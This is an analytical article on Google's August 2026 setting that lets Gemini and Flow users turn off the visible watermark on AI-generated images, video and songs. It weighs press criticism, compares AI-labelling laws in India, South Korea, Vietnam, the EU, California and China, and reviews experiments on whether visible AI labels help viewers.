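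Some people who make pictures and videos felt strongly about the visible mark. In *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a July post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the mark ruined Omni's videos for every purpose "from an instagram post to a feature film". The user didn't care about the invisible watermark. They had considered composing each shot so that they could crop out the logo, but found this too messy with Omni.

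Woodward polled users 37 days before the announcement. Gizmodo wrote in August that the poll was "a few months ago", a small mistake that makes Google look slower than it was. On 24 July, 16 days after Woodward's question, Android Authority reported finding an unfinished option called "Watermark settings" in Gemini's account-switching menu. It found the option through a teardown of version 17.43.11 of the Google app, which means searching the app's code for unreleased features. Android Authority could not tell whether the option would also remove the mark from old pictures, and warned that features found this way do not always reach the public.

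Google had been leaving the sparkle off Ultra subscribers' pictures since November 2025, so it probably already had most of the necessary software, which makes the speed less surprising.

Google announced the finished setting on Friday 14 August. The request on Woodward's list concerned only Nano Banana pictures, but the setting also covered videos and songs. Woodward made an exception for countries where the law requires a visible mark but mentioned none for free accounts. Free users could now get pictures without the sparkle, which Gemini had previously allowed only on Google's most expensive plan.

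Gizmodo called the Friday announcement a "news dump", meaning that Google had released it when few people would notice. This is not very convincing, because Woodward had discussed the request in public five weeks earlier and announced the change on X with a green tick.

### How the setting works

Gemini and Flow have separate switches with different names.

| | Gemini | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the switch | Media watermark | Visible watermarking |
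| Where it is | In Settings, which web users open from the bottom-left corner | In the menu under the profile picture |
| What it covers | Images, videos and songs | Images and videos |
| Who can use the product | Free and paying users | Subscribers to Google's AI plans and users with certain Workspace accounts |

The visible mark seems to be on by default in Gemini. Google's announcement did not state the default, but Android Authority described what happens when a user leaves the setting on, and Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* says Google "normally adds" the sparkle. Google says on the Flow help page that a visible watermark "can be added" and that users can control it with the switch, but does not say whether the switch is on by default.

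The default matters because many people never change their settings. If the mark is on by default, Gemini users who don't know about the setting will keep making images with the sparkle, as they did before August.

Search Engine Journal reported that the choice applies to everything the user makes from then on. A user who wants the sparkle back has to return to the menu. Someone who wants the mark off a picture from July still has to crop it or make a new one.

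In *No external tools needed* (2026), a web developer who tested the setting on 19 August, five days after the announcement, found no switch for the visible watermark in the Gemini mobile app. Turning the mark off on the Gemini website, however, also removed it from images and videos made in the app. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* also found no switch in the mobile apps and expected one soon. Tom's Guide said readers could use either the app or the website, but that the setting might not have reached every account.

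Google was partly to blame for the confusion. Search Engine Journal could not open Google's help pages for the new setting on the day of its report, so users had to rely on posts on X and journalists' instructions. Google also did not explain how the change applies to music. A song is audio, so the visible mark is presumably on the accompanying artwork or video.

Woodward did not say when the option would come to Google Search or how it would work there. It is unclear whether Search has it yet.

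### Google's defence

Woodward began the announcement with "Papercut fixed". In software, a papercut is a small fault that repeatedly annoys users. TechRadar noted that Google gave no specific reason for the change, and took the word to mean that the logos had frustrated people who wanted files without them.

When Google introduced a visible mark for Veo videos in May 2025, it described the mark very differently, as "an additional step to help people identify AI-generated content" (Google, 2025). The Flow help page still gives this as the mark's purpose, next to the instructions for switching it off.

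These descriptions are compatible because they concern different people. The sparkle annoys someone who makes a slide, but on a realistic picture of a flood it helps strangers who might otherwise believe the picture. Since August, the person who makes the image has decided whether viewers see the mark.

In a fuller defence, Woodward said Google was balancing creative control against safety. Woodward cited SynthID and the C2PA metadata as the safety measures, but Google was already adding both to its images before August. The new setting therefore gave people more control over the images they make without giving viewers anything in return.

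On 13 August, Google published Credentio, free code that lets other companies' programs check Content Credentials without sending the file to Google. Search Engine Journal reported that nearly 40 of Google's own products already used it. If many developers adopt the code, people may be able to read the signed record in more places. But the code would not help with pictures that lose their record on the way to a social feed, and a visible mark would have been most useful on those pictures.

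Google's refusal in July to change the celebrity limits is better evidence of a balance than anything in the August announcement, because it shows that Google was not granting every popular request to loosen Gemini's rules.

Other writers made a stronger case for the change than Woodward did. Android Authority had argued in July that dropping the mark made "perfect sense", partly because Google's own AI Studio no longer added it. The web developer who tested the setting pointed out that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, attached C2PA metadata but no visible mark, like ChatGPT. In Spider's Web's *Szykujcie się na prawdziwy zalew slopu. Dzięki, Google* (2026), Maciej Gajewski added Meta to the companies that do without one. (The Polish title means "Get ready for a real flood of slop. Thanks, Google".)

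This comparison is the best argument for Google. If only one large company insists on a visible mark, people who want to deceive others can use a different company's product, and the mark mostly inconveniences the honest users who stay. The argument is less comforting when applied to the whole industry, because every company can cite the others as a reason to drop its mark, and viewers end up with no visible marks at all.

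Gajewski also reported that Google said it made the change because users were already cutting the marks out on a large scale. Woodward's announcement contains no such explanation, and TechRadar found no stated reason. Tom's Guide gave the same explanation, but as its own opinion. It is probably just a reasonable guess at Google's thinking.

### Gizmodo's argument

In the headline of Tom McKay's article, Gizmodo accused Google of opening "the Gates of AI Slop Hell". McKay's conclusion is much milder. He calls the decision "another little landmark" on the way to a world where nobody can recognise AI images at face value.

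McKay reaches this conclusion by going through the three marks. The sparkle and the metadata are both easy to remove, and a person spreading disinformation may not need to remove the metadata, since social media services often strip it anyway. SynthID, the invisible watermark, is much harder to remove. McKay cites an Ars Technica test in which repeatedly degrading a picture weakened the watermark, but only after the picture had become too blurry to use.

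McKay worries that people will deliberately attack SynthID, which Google did not design to withstand such attacks. Two commercial services already claimed to defeat it, and free tools and written guides were also available. The remaining safeguards can all fail, and even when they work, they don't help someone who only looks at the picture.

One of McKay's examples suggests that SynthID is harder to beat than the article implies. McKay cites an online guide whose author needed weeks of work and 123,000 pairs of images to find changes that fooled the detector some of the time, which is much harder than cropping a corner. But if one person publishes a method that others can use, nobody else has to repeat that work.

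McKay was also too quick to judge the people who wanted the sparkle gone. McKay describes removing visible evidence of AI as the "top priority" of many enthusiasts, but the request came sixth on Woodward's list, behind others such as folders for chats. The complaints on Google's forum don't fit the accusation very well either. The Omni user didn't object to the invisible watermark, and Lashari, whose videos the sparkle had spoiled, said SynthID caused no problems. Someone who wanted to hide their use of AI would presumably object to both marks. These are only two people, but McKay offers no evidence about anyone's motives.

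The article also conflates slop and disinformation. Slop is a nuisance mainly because there is so much of it. A viewer may know that a picture of a kitten in a spacesuit came from AI and still be tired of seeing such pictures. Disinformation works only if viewers believe the picture. A visible mark could make disinformation less convincing, but it's less obvious that the mark ever reduced slop. People could already make unlimited slop with tools that added no mark, and McKay does not show that the sparkle made anyone publish less of it.

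Google had not responded to Gizmodo's request for comment when the article appeared.

### If anyone could crop it, does the switch matter?

McKay's case has an awkward tension, because if the sparkle took no effort to remove, a switch that removes it cannot have changed much. Gizmodo's subheading describes the update as a way for "AI slop artists" to skip the cropping, which makes it sound like a minor convenience. How much the switch changes depends on who is making the picture.

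The new setting saves only a few seconds for someone determined to deceive people. Before August, they could already crop out the sparkle, remove it with a website or with Magic Eraser, a tool in Google's own photo app, or make the picture with ChatGPT instead. They still have to deal with SynthID if they expect anybody to check.

People who publish AI pictures in bulk gain a little more. If removing a sparkle takes 20 seconds, someone who posts 200 pictures a day would save a little over an hour each day. But anyone working at that scale could already automate the removal, or pay to use Google's models through its developer service, which did not add the sparkle. The setting mostly helps smaller operators who use the free app and edit by hand.

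The switch makes the biggest difference to casual users who never bothered to crop out the sparkle watermark. Many of them will still leave it on, because that appears to be the default.

The problem is that the mark stays off once a user turns it off. A teacher might turn it off in September to make clean slides, then in November make a realistic picture of a city bus in floodwater as a joke and send it to friends, one of whom posts it publicly. The teacher never decided to hide where that picture came from and may have forgotten about the setting. Before August, they would have had to crop the mark out of the flood picture, and they probably wouldn't have bothered.

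Cropping and the switch both remove the visible mark, but cropping takes a small effort for each picture, which people make only when they care about that picture. The switch has to be set only once. That makes it convenient for honest users, but it can also remove the mark from pictures that nobody meant to disguise.

The number of pictures that lose their sparkle because of the new setting depends on what share would have had it cropped out anyway, and what share of the rest come from accounts with the mark turned off. Neither figure is public. Suppose people post 1,000 realistic Gemini pictures online. If 300 would have been cropped anyway and a fifth of the other 700 come from accounts with the mark off, 140 pictures lose their sparkle because of the setting. If only 100 would have been cropped and half of the other 900 come from such accounts, 450 do. These numbers are invented, but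 they show why people can agree on how easy cropping is and still disagree about the setting. Google could settle part of the argument by publishing how many accounts have turned the mark off.

Many viewers would have overlooked the sparkle anyway, so far fewer people are likely to be misled because of the switch than will see an unmarked picture. However, a single convincing fake can reach a very large audience.

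### What the other reviewers thought

Amanda Caswell, who wrote the Tom's Guide article, welcomed the change. People were already cropping the mark out or paying for editing tools, and now they could get a clean picture directly. She thought this was good for presentations and mock-ups, where the sparkle could be glaring.

Caswell also said that a visible mark helps when people come across a realistic image without context, and matters less when the picture is obviously an illustration or part of a larger design. This is persuasive, but it better supports a setting that depends on what the picture shows. Google's setting, like the Ultra exemption before it, applies regardless of content, so a user who turns the mark off to make cartoons also turns it off for realistic news scenes.

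Google could have let users choose each time they downloaded a picture, or kept the mark on realistic scenes and removed it from drawings. Either design would have followed Caswell's reasoning more closely than a single switch for everything. But a question at every download would annoy users, though less than having to crop out the mark. Software would also sometimes confuse drawings with realistic pictures, and users would complain about that too.

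Tom's Guide reminded readers that even with the sparkle turned off, they must still follow the rules of the sites where they post. YouTube, for example, asks creators to label realistic content about a person, place or event if it shows something that never happened. Such rules could replace some of what the sparkle did, but they rely on the person who posts the picture, whereas the sparkle showed viewers that AI was used even if that person forgot to label it or didn't know the rule.

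TechRadar was less enthusiastic. It said the change brought Gemini into line with ChatGPT, but warned that AI content would now be "trickier than ever" to spot. It suggested that people might do better to assume everything is AI unless they have good reason to think otherwise. This is fairly good advice for a strange picture from an unknown account, and was before August too, since so many AI tools added no visible mark. But as a general habit it would harm people who share real photographs. A resident who photographs a bus in floodwater, for example, needs people to believe the picture and may have no quick way to prove it is genuine.

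The web developer who tested the setting expected little effect, because Gemini had been the exception among the major services. But the developer also observed that people had come to recognise the star as the sign of a Gemini picture, and that making it optional would weaken this association. People who had learned to look for the star might now wrongly conclude that a picture without it did not come from Gemini. That conclusion was already unsafe because of Gemini's exemptions for paying users, and the August change extended the problem to free accounts.

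Gajewski's article in Spider's Web, like McKay's, is more careful than its alarming headline. Gajewski accepts the main arguments for the change but still considers it a real loss, because the sparkle gave ordinary people a quick, intuitive signal. This is the critics' strongest point, and it holds even if the mark never stopped a liar, because viewers could still use it to recognize AI images from honest or careless people.

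McKay's last complaint was about the exception for countries that require the mark. McKay quoted Woodward's description of it and added only "Ah", implying that Google keeps the sparkle only where it has no choice. That is slightly unfair, since users everywhere can leave it on, but Google now requires it only where a government does.

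## August 2026: where the law still requires a visible mark

Woodward's announcement, which Thurrott reproduces, made an exception for countries where the visible mark is "required by law", but did not name them. Google names them on its help page for Flow, where it says the tool automatically adds a visible watermark to images and videos if the user lives in India, South Korea or Vietnam.

That page is about Flow, and Google gave no separate list for Gemini when it announced the setting. Search Engine Journal thought Gemini probably followed the same rule in the same three countries. That seems right, since the law doesn't depend on which Google product made a picture.

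Reports conflict on whether paying subscribers in the three countries can turn off the visible watermark. Thairath Online's *Google Allows Users to Toggle AI Watermarks on Images, Videos, and Music* (2026) cites unnamed reports that only Ultra subscribers there would get the switch, and that organisational and educational accounts would not get it at all. Google's Flow page, which is the better evidence for Flow, lists other benefits of Ultra but no exception to the automatic watermark. An Ultra exemption would also be hard to reconcile with Woodward's explanation, because none of the three laws depends on what a customer pays.

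The rule depends on where the person making the picture is, so someone in Germany can turn the sparkle off, make a realistic picture and send it to a friend in Delhi, who will see no mark. All three laws took effect between January and March 2026.

### India leaves no room for a switch

India's rules are the closest match to what Google does. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover "synthetically generated information": computer-generated or altered images, video and audio that show a person or event in a way people would probably take for real. The definition excludes cartoons and routine editing that doesn't change what a picture means.

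The rules apply to intermediaries, the legal term for companies that host or carry other people's content. Companies whose tools let users make synthetic media also count. They must label realistic output prominently and, as far as technically possible, add permanent metadata or a similar hidden record. They must not let users remove or suppress the label, so an option to turn it off for realistic images would break the rules.

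Whether the sparkle is prominent enough is less certain. The ministry's draft of October 2025 would have required a label covering at least 10% of the picture. On a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that is a square about 316 pixels on each side, far larger than Gemini's sparkle. The ministry dropped the figure from the final rules but still required the label to be prominent. A regulator could still reasonably ask whether a small symbol without words meets that requirement, given that one developer overlooked the sparkle while comparing pictures for their watermarks.

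Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answers with technical tools, and label the post if it is synthetic. These duties matter for images that arrive without a sparkle, either because someone cropped it out or because the image came from abroad.

### South Korea and Vietnam ask for less than Google does

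South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, puts the labelling duty on businesses that provide AI products or services, including foreign businesses that serve Korean users. People who only use those products or services, such as a designer making a poster, have no labelling duty under the Act.

The government's detailed rules under the Act let a business label ordinary AI output with a mark that only software can read, provided it also tells the user at least once that AI made the result. But if sound, images or video are hard to tell from reality, the business must inform people in a way they can clearly recognise. The notice can be less obtrusive on a work of art, so that it doesn't spoil the work. The government promised not to impose fines, which go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), for at least the first year.

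Google could therefore let Korean users turn off the sparkle on cartoons and rely on SynthID and a notice in the app. On the Flow page, however, Google does not distinguish between cartoons and realistic scenes. Marking everything is safer for Google, because the alternative is software that decides whether each picture looks real, and Google would break the law whenever that software misclassified a realistic picture and left it unmarked. As a result, Korean users get a sparkle on many pictures that would not have deceived anyone.

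Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. It requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to give images, video and audio a machine-readable marking, which software can detect but which need not be visible to people. Deployers, who use an AI system in their work or business, must add an easily recognisable label to content that imitates a real person's appearance or voice, or recreates a real event.

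Under that division, SynthID appears to cover Google's duty as a provider, and the visible label would be the responsibility of a deployer, such as an advertising agency in Hanoi. Google may have concluded that it is also a deployer, since it both builds the models and runs Gemini as a service, or it may simply be cautious about a new law. Most systems already operating got 12 months to comply, so Google was probably marking pictures earlier than it had to.

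Woodward's phrase "required by law" therefore fits India well, South Korea partly and Vietnam only on a cautious reading.

### Europe requires a hidden mark from Google and a disclosure from publishers

Users in the European Union can turn the sparkle off. In *Konec viditelného značení u Gemini* ("The end of visible marking in Gemini"), published on a Czech technology site the day after Google's announcement, Vaculík (2026) included a screenshot of the setting and told readers that it worked in the EU. This is further evidence against the forum theory, relayed by PiunikaWeb in March, that the EU's AI Act was the reason for unwanted Veo marks.

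Google's decision to make the visible watermark optional is compatible with the EU's new requirement to label realistic AI content, although Vaculík thought it went somewhat against the trend. Article 50 of the AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. *KI-Wasserzeichen in Texten* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that providers develop an AI system and put it on the market, while deployers use it professionally and publish the results.

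Providers must mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. The marking must be effective, reliable and robust as far as technically feasible. It doesn't have to be visible, so Google can meet this duty with SynthID and Content Credentials.

Deployers must disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or sound recording that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The disclosure must be clear and given no later than when a person first encounters the content. For obviously artistic or satirical work, the deployer can disclose in a way that doesn't interfere with enjoying it.

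This division has a large gap because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a deepfake as a joke for friends normally doesn't have to label it, though a newspaper that publishes one does. The August setting probably makes the most difference for these casual users.

In Germany, a professional who turns off the sparkle watermark has to label a deepfake some other way before publishing it. Leaving the sparkle on may not be enough, since not every viewer knows what it means.

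#### When the European duties began

Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, 12 days before Google's announcement. But the EU gave some providers longer through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. The European Commission had proposed giving AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026 instead. The 2 August date still applies to new systems and to deployers of deepfakes.

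The extra months probably made little difference to Gemini's pictures, which already carried SynthID and, on the newer models, Content Credentials. They mattered more for text, which Article 50 also covers. According to Januschewsky, OpenAI announced only on 5 October that text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex would get an invisible watermark, and that this would apply only in the EU. Businesses that use OpenAI's models in their own software can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

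Google, by contrast, applies SynthID to pictures everywhere, and it told users of its developer forum that API calls need no extra setting for the watermark. This helps small European companies that build their own picture apps on a Google model, because they may count as providers themselves and would struggle to develop a robust watermark.

#### What the code of practice adds

The Commission also organised a voluntary code of practice to help companies follow Article 50. Its first draft, published in December 2025, called for providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique was good enough. Google's two hidden marks closely match that design.

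For deployers, the draft proposed a common icon containing a two-letter abbreviation for artificial intelligence, such as "AI" in English or "KI" in German. On a picture, the icon would have to be clearly visible and stay in a fixed place. It would resemble the "ai" box that Google tested in April 2025 much more than the sparkle that replaced it. With a shared icon, viewers would have to learn only one symbol instead of a different logo for each company. But the code is voluntary, so it cannot make Google's visible mark a legal requirement.

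#### Small edits

Article 50 does not require providers to mark output when the AI only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user supplied. Using Gemini to brighten a photograph might fall under this exception, but Google promised to put SynthID on every picture that people edit in the app.

A similar dispute arose after Anthropic began watermarking text from its chatbot, Claude. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, describes complaints from small businesses and online communities that Anthropic's approach may go further than the Act requires. Anthropic accepts that a detected mark shows only that Claude may have processed the content, not that Claude wrote it. Similarly, a SynthID watermark on a photograph does not show whether AI brightened the sky or added a fake flood. Content Credentials can record which edit was made, if they are still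 in the file.

### California makes the visible mark an option

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is the law that most closely resembles Google's new design. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. AB 853 later moved that date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

The Act applies to companies that make a generative AI system with more than one million monthly users or visitors, if people in California can use it. It covers images, video and audio but not text. These companies must do three things, and Google has something in place for each.

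| What the Act requires | What Google offers | Where there is room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden disclosure in every file, with the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier | SynthID and Content Credentials | Ordinary handling often deletes the credentials, which hold most of the detail |
| The option to add a visible disclosure that identifies the content as AI-made | The Media watermark setting | The sparkle has no words and is easy to crop out |
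| A free, public tool that checks whether the company's AI made or altered a file | Checks in Gemini and Google's Search tools | Gemini requires an account and limits the number of checks |

The Act lets the user decide whether to include the visible disclosure, but any disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and understandable to a reasonable person. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, "to the extent technically feasible". A company could argue that no mark in a corner can resist cropping, but it would be harder to argue that a reasonable person would understand a star without words.

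Google has a stronger case on the hidden disclosure. The information can be in the file or on a permanent website that the file links to, and the Act requires it only to the extent that this is feasible and reasonable. The Act also lets a company limit access to its detection tool to protect the security of its system, which probably makes Gemini's quota easier to defend. A company that breaks the rules risks a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

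California's Act may have prompted Google's new setting, which was released 12 days after the Act took effect. The law gives Google a reason to offer a switch. Until August, Gemini left the sparkle off Ultra subscribers' images, so unless Google had another control, those users had no option to include a visible mark. The new setting gives all users that option.

But Woodward presented the change as a response to complaints and did not mention California. The Act also did not require Google to let free users remove the sparkle, since it gives people a right to add a visible disclosure but not to omit one. Google could have complied by letting Ultra subscribers turn the mark on and leaving it on everyone else's pictures.

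### China allows exceptions too

TechRadar named China among the countries that require visible watermarks. China does have such a law, but Google does not offer Gemini in mainland China, so the law has little effect on who can use the new setting.

China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require companies to add a visible label to AI content that could mislead people, and a hidden one to the file's metadata. A national standard requires the label on a picture to include words showing that AI made it, in letters whose height is at least 5% of the picture's shorter side.

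Even here, a user can ask for a version without the visible label. The company may agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling the content, but it must record who received the file and keep that record for at least six months. By contrast, Gemini users outside the three excluded countries can turn off the sparkle without promising to label anything themselves.

### One fake politician in three places

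Suppose someone uses Gemini to make a fake but realistic picture of a well-known politician accepting an envelope of cash, wants no visible mark on it, and posts it on a large social network. Gemini may refuse to make the picture, because Google limits pictures of famous people. If it does make it, the marking laws in India, Germany and California lead to very different results.

| Where the person makes and posts it | Google | The person who posts it | The social network |
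|---|---|---|---|
| India | Must add a prominent visible label and, where feasible, a hidden record | Must answer the network's question about whether it is synthetic | Must check the answer and label the picture |
| Germany | Must add a machine-readable mark | Must disclose the deepfake if acting professionally | No labelling duty under the AI Act |
| California | Must add a hidden disclosure and offer a visible one | No labelling duty under the AI Transparency Act | From January 2027, must let users see provenance data that it finds in the file |

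In India, users cannot turn off the sparkle watermark, and even a labelled picture may be prohibited. The same rules require companies to stop their tools from making synthetic media that falsely shows a real person's conduct in a way likely to deceive. A fake picture of a real person taking a bribe fits that description well. Platforms must also take down unlawful content within three hours of a court order or government notice.

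In Germany, the result depends on who made the picture. A political consultant who uses it in a campaign is acting professionally and must tell viewers that AI made it. The consultant could put a plain notice on the picture, or perhaps in a caption if everyone who sees the picture also sees the caption. A student who posts it for fun probably has no such duty under the AI Act, although the politician might still sue over the false accusation. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so, but it doesn't guarantee that this picture will get one.

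In California, the consultant and the student can turn off the sparkle without breaking the AI Transparency Act, which regulates companies, not the people who post pictures. But if a political committee uses the picture in an advertisement, another state law, AB 2355, requires a notice that AI generated or substantially altered the advertisement. The student has no comparable duty, so a picture the student posts could reach California voters with only hidden marks.

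From 1 January 2027, AB 853 will require large platforms in California to check for provenance data that follows a widely used standard and give users an easy way to inspect it. It will also bar them from knowingly removing that data when keeping it is technically feasible. These rules would help with the original file, but not with a screenshot unless the platform can also detect SynthID.

A screenshot of the picture could also reach India within minutes. Google's automatic watermark would not help, because the maker lives in California. The Indian platform would still have to ask the uploader whether the picture was synthetic, and the uploader might not know.

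## What experiments show about visible AI labels

Gizmodo's complaint and the labelling laws are both based on the assumption that a visible mark helps viewers. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2023, but nearly always with worded labels such as "AI-generated", like those that social networks add to posts. Gemini's sparkle is a small symbol with no words. No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of Google's August change, so any estimate has to come from studies of other labels.

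### People recognise AI pictures only slightly better than chance

The sparkle matters largely because people often fail to recognise AI pictures without it. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed "Real or Not", a Microsoft online game that shows players 15 pictures and asks whether each one is real. In one week of August 2024, about 12,500 people judged roughly 287,000 pictures and were right 62% of the time.

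Players recognised 63% of the AI pictures and, going by the published totals, about 59% of the real ones. Answering "AI" every time would have scored higher overall, at about 67%, because about two-thirds of the pictures came from AI.

Players did best with images of people and worst with landscapes and city scenes, which suggests that a fake photograph of a flooded street would be hard to spot. They also got fewer than half right when AI had replaced a single object in a real photograph, the sort of edit Gemini users can now request in a sentence. The three pictures that players misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of answers were correct for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan that had unnatural-looking light and colours.

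Other tests give different scores. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people were 54% accurate on pictures from Midjourney and real photographs chosen to be difficult. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76% of AI images, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32% to 99%. A researcher can therefore get a high or low average by choosing different pictures, and the results depend more on the particular collection than on people's general ability to recognise AI images.

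Even older generators can make convincing faces. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people to rate 320 faces made by early versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator. Only 82 of the faces reliably looked AI-made to participants.

Viewers may also get better at spotting AI images. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which tested people on portraits from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3, presents its results as a snapshot, partly because people may learn new cues as they see more AI pictures. But none of these tests used Nano Banana, and Roca and colleagues expected people to score lower on newer models than they did in their study.

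The tests are also easier than real life in one respect. Participants know that some of the pictures are fake and are trying to find them, and Pavão's participants spent about seven seconds on each one. People scrolling through a feed haven't been told to look for fakes. A good AI picture will probably fool many viewers who get no other help, so a mark could tell them something they would not work out for themselves.

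### Nobody has measured how many viewers notice the sparkle

A mark can only help viewers who see it. In a second experiment, Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people 240 faces, some real and some AI-made, for four seconds each while a camera tracked the participants' eyes. Some faces had a white box in the bottom-right corner, the same corner as the sparkle, that read "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". Participants had to look away from the centre of the face to read the label.

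When an AI face had a label, participants' eyes stopped on the picture about 4% more often, and each stop was about 5% shorter. The total viewing time barely changed. The researchers interpret this as a change in how people explore a face, but they counted stops anywhere on the picture, including the corner with the label. Some of the extra stops may simply have been glances at the label. (They also recorded brain activity, but the differences they report are too uncertain to rest much on.)

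This shows that a label in the corner attracts some attention, but not what share of viewers would notice a sparkle. The conditions also made the label unusually easy to notice. Participants sat with their heads on a rest, looked at one picture at a time, and had many chances to learn where the label would be. On a phone, the picture is smaller and the viewer may move on after a second.

Asking people afterwards whether they saw a mark is cheaper than tracking their eyes, but their answers can be badly wrong. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of participants who saw an AI label before a conversation with a chatbot later said they remembered it, but 29.5% of those who saw no label also said they remembered one. If 30% of people in a survey said they remembered a sparkle on a picture, it might be that hardly anyone had seen it.

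*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage et al., 2025) compared ten label designs on mocked-up social media posts, varying the wording, icon and position. The study excluded participants who answered a question about the label's content incorrectly, leaving 911. This is a reasonable way to compare designs, because someone who hasn't read a label can't have an opinion about it. But it makes the results a poor guide to Gemini's sparkle, because a mark doesn't help people who overlook it, and the study would have excluded them.

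Research on advertising suggests a better method. *Now you see me, now you don't* (2025) describes an experiment in which 152 Instagram users scrolled through an imitation feed of 29 posts, including eight advertisements, while eye-tracking software recorded where they looked. Researchers could run almost the same experiment with Gemini images, half of them marked with the sparkle, and then ask participants who had looked at the sparkle what it meant to them.

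Hany Farid told Mashable that most people would probably miss the Veo mark, and the Mexico City pothole video fooled viewers despite its logo. These are the best evidence so far on whether people notice visible marks, but neither measures how many do.

### A label in words makes people a little more sceptical

Researchers have much more evidence about what happens when people do see a label. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw the post with no label, and others saw it with one of several warnings. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

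In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, which is a small effect. A standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person. If the answers followed a bell curve, the label would make a person of average belief more sceptical than about 56% of people who saw no label, instead of 50%.

A label that called the picture "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-generated" did. In the second experiment, a label saying both that AI had generated the picture and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. "AI-generated" describes only the picture's origin, so people have to decide for themselves whether to believe the claim.

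Labels did less to discourage sharing. Taken together, they reduced people's stated willingness to share by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second, but labels that mentioned only AI tended to have little effect on what people said they would do with the post. This weakens Gizmodo's suggestion that removing the sparkle will help slop spread, although what people actually share may differ from what they say they would share.

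#### Does a label help people tell true from false?

Every image in those two experiments was AI-generated and misleading, so more scepticism was always an improvement. Real feeds also contain true stories illustrated with AI images and false stories illustrated with real photographs.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 experiment in which 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 posts each. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw "AI-Generated" in the top-right corner of AI pictures, and in one group the researchers deliberately put some labels on the wrong pictures.

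When an AI picture accompanied a false claim, participants correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. Labels also made participants less willing to believe true claims that came with labelled AI pictures, and made groups that saw them more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs.

Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 against 0.47 for the group without labels, on a scale where zero means guessing. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what lawmakers hope for. Participants seem to have taken an AI label to mean "false" and no label to mean "true". If a charity illustrated an appeal about a real flood with an AI picture, an accurate label could make some readers doubt that the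 flood had happened.

The benefit may have been small partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers told everyone to look for false claims, and even without a label, participants rejected more than four-fifths of the false claims with AI pictures, which left little room for improvement. A label might do more for people who are not already suspicious, provided they notice it. But labels might also do less outside the experiment, because the researchers explained them in advance, and people who come across Gemini's sparkle watermark usually get no explanation.

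#### Labels work better on the picture than on the story

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a larger effect with a narrower question. In April 2025, they asked 877 German Instagram users whether the event in each picture really took place. Each person saw twelve posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI pictures. Three of the six AI pictures carried labels, except in a comparison group that saw none.

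The label "AI-generated" lowered belief that the event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, or about nine points on a scale from 0 to 100. The label "misleading" had almost exactly the same effect, which doesn't fit well with Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that stronger words work better. The German word for "misleading" may differ in strength from the English one, or people may have become warier of anything called AI between 2023 and 2025.

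The sample was young and well educated, with an average age of 31. Older participants tended to believe the AI pictures more, by about six points for every 30 years of age. A sample with more older people might therefore have included more viewers who needed a warning, although there was no clear sign that the label's effect varied with age.

The studies' results may differ partly because participants answered different questions. A label about a picture's origin bears directly on whether the picture shows a real event, but only indirectly on whether the accompanying story is true. Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment fits this explanation, since telling people that AI had generated a picture lowered its credibility by 0.23 standard deviations and belief in the claim by 0.18. Labels therefore seem to work best for the modest purpose Gizmodo had in mind, helping people recognise AI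 pictures.

These results don't carry over to text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested arguments about public policy, on subjects such as drug imports and college athletes' pay, and found that labels did not make them less persuasive. One likely explanation is that an argument gives the same reasons whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph persuades people by seeming to prove that something happened. The Debrief reports that in an experiment with more than 400 people, AI labels on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible.

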